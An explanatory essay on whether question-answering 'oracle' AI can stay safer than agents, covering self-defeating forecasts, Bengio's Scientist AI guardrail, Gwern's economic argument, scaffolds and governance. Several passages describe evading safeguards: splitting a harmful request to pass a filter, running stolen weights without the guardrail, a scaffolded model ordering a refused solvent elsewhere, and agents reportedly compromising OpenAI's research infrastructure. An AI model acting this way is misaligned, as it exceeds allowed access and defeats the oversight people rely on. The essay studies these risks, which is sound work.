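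People may want a warning to turn out wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose the battery maker asks how likely this year's cells are to cause a serious fire. The risk is 30% if nobody reads the answer, but if she reads "30%", she recalls the cells and the risk falls to 2%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that forecasts of possible risks should defeat themselves in this way. It also describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model, so nobody has to discard real ones.

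The method removes the oracle's incentive to cause a bank run, but it can't guarantee that there won't be one. If the risk of a run would be 60% without any forecast, the oracle will forecast 60%, and depositors who read that may withdraw their money and raise the risk to 99%.

Scoring only hidden answers also takes many questions. If the program hides one answer in 100, the battery maker has to ask 20,000 questions to get 200 scores, although she can put many questions in each hidden batch. She can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would be predicting a world in which people read the second. The automatic system also needs a way to check the answer. It can score a forecast of how long a known liquid will last if the laboratory tests that liquid anyway. It can't score a new recipe that nobody has read unless a machine makes the liquid, and then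 the answer affects the world.

For questions like that, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. The battery maker could list 32 liquids that her chemists have checked for toxic gases, make the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, and score the oracle on how much better its choice performs. Because people read the answers, she should ask only about outcomes that the answers do not affect. She could ask which liquid will last longest in a test, but not which one investors will like best, because announcing the oracle's answer may decide that. She must also finish scoring each answer before asking for the next. Otherwise, several choices that are safe separately might combine into something dangerous.

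### Choosing between accurate answers

In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, as if someone outside the system had set the number by hand. The predictor can then estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published. They suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the records to the training data, so that the predictor can learn these effects.

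A separate piece of code decides what to publish. It looks for an announcement *q* that satisfies

*q* = the predictor's estimate of the risk, given that the system publishes *q*

Both 5% and 99% pass the test in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues would choose between such answers using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. Under that rule, the code would publish 5%.

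This is much better than leaving the choice to training, but it makes the published forecast partly a policy decision. Somebody has to decide whose harm counts, and a bank's owners and depositors may disagree about that. Also, if depositors learn that the code always selects the less alarming of two accurate forecasts, they may stop finding "5%" reassuring, and then 5% may no longer be accurate. The predictor would have to account for that reaction too.

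Sometimes no announcement passes. Suppose the battery maker recalls the cells only if the announced risk is above 10%. An announcement of 10% or less leaves the true risk at 30%, and any higher announcement reduces it to 2%, so no forecast comes true. Bengio and colleagues then let the code publish the forecast that comes closest. In whole percentages that is 11%, which misses the true risk by nine points, while 10% misses it by 20. She rightly recalls the cells, but she can't learn from the 11% how dangerous they were or how safe they are now. An oracle that predicts the effects of interventions can give her two more useful numbers, 30% without a recall and 2% with one, and she can then make the decision herself.

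### Honest answers to people with bad aims

An oracle without goals gives no protection against a user who wants to hurt people, because it has no preference about whether anyone lives or dies. If a poisoner asks which gas an overheated cell releases and how to produce more of it, the oracle gives the answer that best fits the evidence, which is the same answer a safety engineer would get. People can trust the oracle because its answers don't depend on what anyone hopes to achieve with them, but this also makes it as useful to the poisoner as to the engineer.

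Any refusal has to come from somewhere else, such as a filter on questions or the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues put around their predictor. The poisoner may get past a filter by splitting the request into questions that each look harmless, especially if the system keeps no memory between them. Someone who steals the model can run the predictor without the guardrail. One commenter on Wentworth's scenario saw it mainly as a problem of dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, and recommended keeping the model's weights private and tightly controlling what the released version can do. Those measures would keep the oracle away from many poisoners, but would not help a well-meaning user who forgot to ask about the bomb.

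## Would a question-answering system be turned into an agent?

Suppose the battery maker's oracle is safe as long as it only answers questions. Her engineers could still connect it to a laboratory robot in an afternoon, and her competitors may already be using agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents should outcompete AIs that only answer questions, for two reasons. The first is economic, since an AI is slower when people have to approve every action. The second is that an AI that can act also learns and reasons better.

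If the only problem is that people are slow, an oracle could be as intelligent as any agent, and the danger is that impatient owners will turn it into an agent or buy one instead. If acting also makes an AI more intelligent, oracles would fall behind on the hard research questions they are supposed to answer. But neither claim implies that a safe oracle is impossible. Even if companies are certain to build agents, an AI without goals might still be able to answer hard questions honestly.

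### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Each further speedup of one part of a process helps less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose that in a five-day research cycle, the AI needs four days to analyse the last results and run the next experiment, and a person needs one day to review the work. If the AI's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole cycle becomes 5 / (1 + 4/*s*) times as fast.

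| Speed of the AI's part | Cycle with review | Cycle without review |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 5 days | 4 days |
| 10 times as fast | 1.4 days | 0.4 days |
| 100 times as fast | 1.04 days | 0.04 days |
| Unlimited | 1 day | Almost no time |

Improving the AI cannot make the cycle more than five times as fast while the review stays in place. The temptation to drop the review grows as the AI improves. Dropping it saves a fifth of the time at the AI's original speed, but once the AI is 100 times as fast, dropping it makes the cycle 26 times as fast as it would be with the review.

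Hiring more reviewers would let a company run more projects at once but would not shorten any of them. To finish projects sooner, it might review only one cycle in four, and later one in twenty. The oracle could become an agent without anyone deciding to make it one, as reviews became rarer and quicker until reviewers no longer stopped anything.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

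The economic claim is weakest where experiments are slow. The battery maker's cells need 125 days of testing however quickly anyone reads the results, so handing her project to an AI would save at most about 7% of the time. In share trading, a person may account for half the delay in each decision, so removing that person would double the speed. Software and AI research resemble share trading more than battery development, because many experiments finish within hours and a failed one usually does little damage.

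### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Gwern supports the claim about intelligence with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so every tool is a special case of an agent. If *T* is the set of all systems that only answer and *A* is the larger set that also includes systems that act, then

best performance in *A* ≥ best performance in *T*

because adding options to a set cannot make its best member worse. Where actions are useless, the best agent does as well as the best tool, and where they help, it does better.

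Gwern says this argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from its early experiments. Gwern also admits that one could accept the proof and still think the best tool is just as intelligent as the best agent, since the inequality allows a tie.

Another limit of the proof is that it compares the best possible systems, while developers only get the ones their training finds, and a larger set of possible systems can be harder to search. It also ignores trust. An accountant who can sign cheques can do everything that one who can't is able to do, but a company may still prefer the second because that accountant can't steal from it.

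Gwern's better evidence is that choosing what to learn next can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the battery maker's cells swell once an additive passes some concentration, and she wants to know which of 1,000 narrow ranges the limit falls in. If she fixes all her tests in advance, she needs 999 cells. If she tests one cell at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, she needs only ten, but at 125 days per test this would take more than three years. A compromise that takes 27 cells and 375 days is to test nine concentrations at once, find which tenth of the range contains the limit, and repeat this twice on the remaining range.

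The saving comes from choosing each test after seeing the last results. An oracle can do this by recommending nine concentrations whenever the battery maker brings it new measurements, and she loses only the time it takes to read the answer. Oracles are at a bigger disadvantage when a task requires millions of such choices, because nobody can approve them all.

Many of Gwern's examples are of that kind. A neural network can learn which parts of its input to focus on, how long to work on a problem and which training examples to study. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional strength by learning to predict moves from human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had reached.

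These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but most of the choices affect only the computer. Concentrating on one sentence in a chemistry paper doesn't give a network goals in the outside world, and AlphaGo's experiments changed only a simulated board. Developers could allow all of this in an oracle. The conflict with safety begins when the system chooses actions that affect people, or when its training rewards it for how useful people found its answers. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more with each layer it controls. That may be true, but developers can still decide how many layers to allow and accept some loss of performance.

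The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects people to build useful agents, and he doesn't think that people must always stay involved. But he argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a fixed body of data. He describes GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. He estimates that pretraining the forklift used 99.9% of the computing power.

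If Barak is right, an oracle need not be much less intelligent than an agent, because both get most of their ability from the same predictor. But his figure describes an old model, and developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. A small share of the computing can also have a large effect on behaviour.

### How a loop turns answers into actions

A scaffold for the electrolyte project prompts the model for the next step, sends the answer to the laboratory robot, and prompts the model again once it has the measurements. Each prompt contains a written aim, a list of available equipment and a record of everything so far. The loop stops when a liquid passes every test or the money runs out.

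An oracle might give each of these answers to a curious chemist. Suppose the model suggests three liquids with 1%, 2% and 3% of an additive, and all three make the cells swell. The model may forget everything between questions, but it can see from the record which liquids have failed. It will probably suggest something else, and the loop will keep pursuing the same aim despite the failures. The system as a whole therefore has a goal in the behavioural sense, even if the model has none.

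| Part of the system | What it contributes | How people can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Written aim | The outcome to pursue | Read it |
| Code | Which actions are allowed and when to stop | Read and test it |
| Record | Partial plans and earlier results | Read it, though it may run to thousands of pages |
| Model's weights | Skill, and perhaps a learned inner goal | Test the model's behaviour |

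If the model has no goal of its own, the battery maker can change what the whole system pursues by editing one sentence. One commenter on Barak's view expects commercial pressure to turn predictors into agents, but thinks these agents would be easier to make safe than other realistic kinds of advanced AI. The commenter also warns that a model prompted to play one character throughout a long task may act on that character's preferences.

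Even if people can read the system's aim, they can't tell from it what methods the system will use. Suppose a supplier refuses to sell the laboratory a restricted solvent. When the code prompts the model for the next step, the model's answer might be to order through another company, because that is how people get around such refusals. The code could block this by accepting orders only from an approved list, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

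The goal becomes much harder to inspect if the developer retrains the model on how often the loop succeeds. The training then rewards whatever leads to a finished battery, and some of the goal may end up in the model's weights rather than in the written aim. Editing the written aim might then no longer change everything the system is trying to do.

A tool can become more like an agent without anyone building a robot laboratory. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a viewer would watch next, but it switched to a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for how recommendations affect what viewers do later. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who called the switch YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The system still only displayed suggestions, but its training now rewarded it for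 influencing people.

Gwern suspects that something similar has happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool. If Google tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase traffic to the site, it is selecting versions for their effects on drivers, whatever the designers intended. Gwern assumes, without documenting it, that Google runs such tests. The example still shows why Bengio's rules for Scientist AI forbid developers from choosing between versions by how well they perform in use.

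### What the leading companies have done

AI companies have turned their question-answering models into agents. OpenAI offers personal agents called Dots, Meta offers one called Muse, and the leading companies also use agents for their own research.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November how often its agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement may be because researchers got better at choosing which tasks to give the agents.

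In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The figure in mid-August was a little over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in the company's data that Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent all day checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. At that volume, people can approve the main results but not every step.

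However, people still guided the agents a good deal. OpenAI found that over the six months before its September account, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. Researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". But a survey of 101 people suggested that they valued the agents highly. The median respondent would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents.

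Anthropic has also moved toward using its AI as an agent. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

The effect on overall progress is smaller than one might expect from these figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the rate, each advance takes about 47% less time. Amdahl's law would predict roughly this speedup if agents did some parts of the work very quickly and left the slow parts to people and computers. But there was no control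 group, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These figures support Gwern's economic claim in a field where experiments are quick and mostly run on computers. They are weaker evidence for the claim about intelligence, because nobody has compared an agent with an equally well-trained model that only gives advice.

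Academic scientists still use AI largely to get answers and drafts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI at least part of the time. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. So there is also demand for AI that a person questions and corrects.

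Agents have also caused trouble at the companies that build them. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. An oracle that could only print answers could not have broken into the infrastructure itself, although a person might have followed bad advice from it.

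### Many small services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI has to be a single agent. He thinks people could instead get very capable AI from many services that each do a bounded job. By Gwern's account, Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that tools for narrow tasks would outcompete agents economically, despite the advantages of agency.

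The battery maker could use one service to propose liquids, another to check them for toxic gases and a third to plan tests. Each would finish its job and stop. She could replace the toxicity checker without changing the others, and none of them would be in charge of getting a battery to market. If the service that proposes liquids missed a danger, a separately trained checker might catch it.

Bostrom objected to an earlier version of this idea. He argued that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before their software was ready. General software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage. Language models have weakened this objection, because one general model, given different instructions, can now perform thousands of bounded services.

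But they have also made the services easy to join together. If a program passes each service's output to the next and repeats the process until a battery is on sale, the combination is an agent again. Drexler himself expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could appear fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. But he claims that people could also have powerful AI in a more manageable form, which might help them deal with the agents.

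### An agent with a predictor at its centre

Bengio now presents Scientist AI as a way to make agents safer, as well as an alternative to them. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people were demanding and building agents, so his group had to explain how a predictor without goals could help. His first answer is to use it as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by companies' existing agents, just as it would withhold risky answers.

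The next stage would make the predictor part of an agent. The code would list possible actions and ask how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety requirement. With invented numbers, the battery project might look like this:

| Possible action | Chance that it leads to a good liquid | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test 40 liquids that chemists have already cleared | 30% | 0.01% |
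| Ask another laboratory for its unpublished failures | 35% | 0.02% |
| Test 40 new compounds of unknown toxicity | 45% | 0.5% |

If the limit on harm is 0.1%, the code rejects the new compounds and requests the other laboratory's records. The preference among the three actions comes from the aim and the limit, which an auditor can read, and not from the predictor.

This directly answers Gwern's economic claim, because a machine could check an action in seconds, while a person might need a day. But a limit that looks strict for one action may be far too loose for a long project. If each of 1,000 actions carried an independent 0.1% risk of serious harm, the chance of serious harm at least once would be 63%. And if the code searches through a huge number of actions for the most promising one, it is more likely to find one whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

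Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could give similar guarantees for an agent after some changes to the training. His group's published safety case, including its theorem, doesn't cover such agents.

### Could people agree to stop at oracles?

In his defence of oracle research, Steven Byrnes argued that however powerful a safe AI becomes, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. He suggested stopping at oracles, because they could provide most of the benefits, such as new technology and better advice. If an oracle wasn't good enough, people could ask it how to build a better one.

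He also thought that an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to enforce. If a company has a restrained agent, a rogue employee might only have to delete the restraints, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. An auditor could also check compliance with a simple rule that the most capable AIs may only "output pixels onto a screen". A rule that allowed cautious agents would lead to continual arguments about how cautious they must be.

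The technical barrier to turning a language model into an agent looks low, since a scaffold can be a short program. Byrnes himself guessed that the barrier was "probably not that high". The rule about pixels is more promising, but it would also have to cover any program that reads the screen. If it applied only to the model, a company could comply and still have a second program copy every answer to a robot. An auditor would have to trace where the answers go and check that a person decides what to do with each one and has enough time to think about it.

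One commenter expected this to fail because having a person technically in the loop may make little difference. The commenter added that a company upgrading its software step by step would insist at every stage that the system was still a narrow tool, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Byrnes wanted to leave narrow robots and automated systems alone but admitted he didn't know exactly where to draw the line.

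Another commenter proposed controlling computer chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity when run in large numbers. Chip controls could slow all advanced AI, but they can't restrict agents without also restricting oracles, because both run on the same chips. They might also leave a large stock of computing power that someone could suddenly exploit if the controls failed.

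A limit on agents might free up computing power for oracles. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which replaced about 85% of what Astra had lost. This was one company moving work between its own models for a week, so it is weak evidence of what a law limiting agents would do. But it suggests that companies would quickly find other uses for the chips.

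Bengio thinks an international agreement is necessary even if his design, Scientist AI, works, because someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than people losing control of AI by accident. He proposed to Wiblin that a group of countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. The countries could use Scientist AI or any other method with strong assurances, so the proposal would not restrict them to oracles.

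Governments have so far supported AI without goals mainly by paying for research. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that in February the two countries named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. In September they promised LawZero money, but neither step restricts anyone who builds agents.

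The companies' own proposals also assume that they will use agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that the public track how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents' actions. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself. Bengio proposes a much stricter rule, that nobody should use an untrusted AI to design the next generation. OpenAI instead aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

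### Will Scientist AI arrive in time?

LawZero had just over 15 researchers when it began in June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). It had raised US$30 million by then and more than US$35 million by August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Some accounts give the launch figure as $40 million, which may be the same amount in Canadian dollars.

At list prices, a typical OpenAI researcher's AI use of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. LawZero's first US$35 million would cover a year of that use for about 58 researchers. OpenAI's own computing costs are lower than list prices, but this comparison leaves out what OpenAI spends on training its models.

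The support from Canada and Germany is much larger. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and secure its own computing power in Canada. LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, so the figure is a maximum, not money already received. Even the full amount would be far less than the billions needed to train a true frontier-scale model, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview.

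Critics object that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In April 2026 Bengio said his group needed more computing power and staff, and had to speed up its engineering over the next year or two. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by about the end of that period. Bengio did not guarantee that his design would be ready. He argued that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that his can reuse most of the data and methods behind existing models.

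LawZero's work might become useful before its models match the largest ones. A smaller predictor could act as a guardrail for someone else's agent, although it might miss dangers that only a more capable system would notice. A large company could also adopt the design. Bengio thinks the leading companies have the money but are too absorbed in competing with each other to try a different method. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to risk trying one, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither named such a company.
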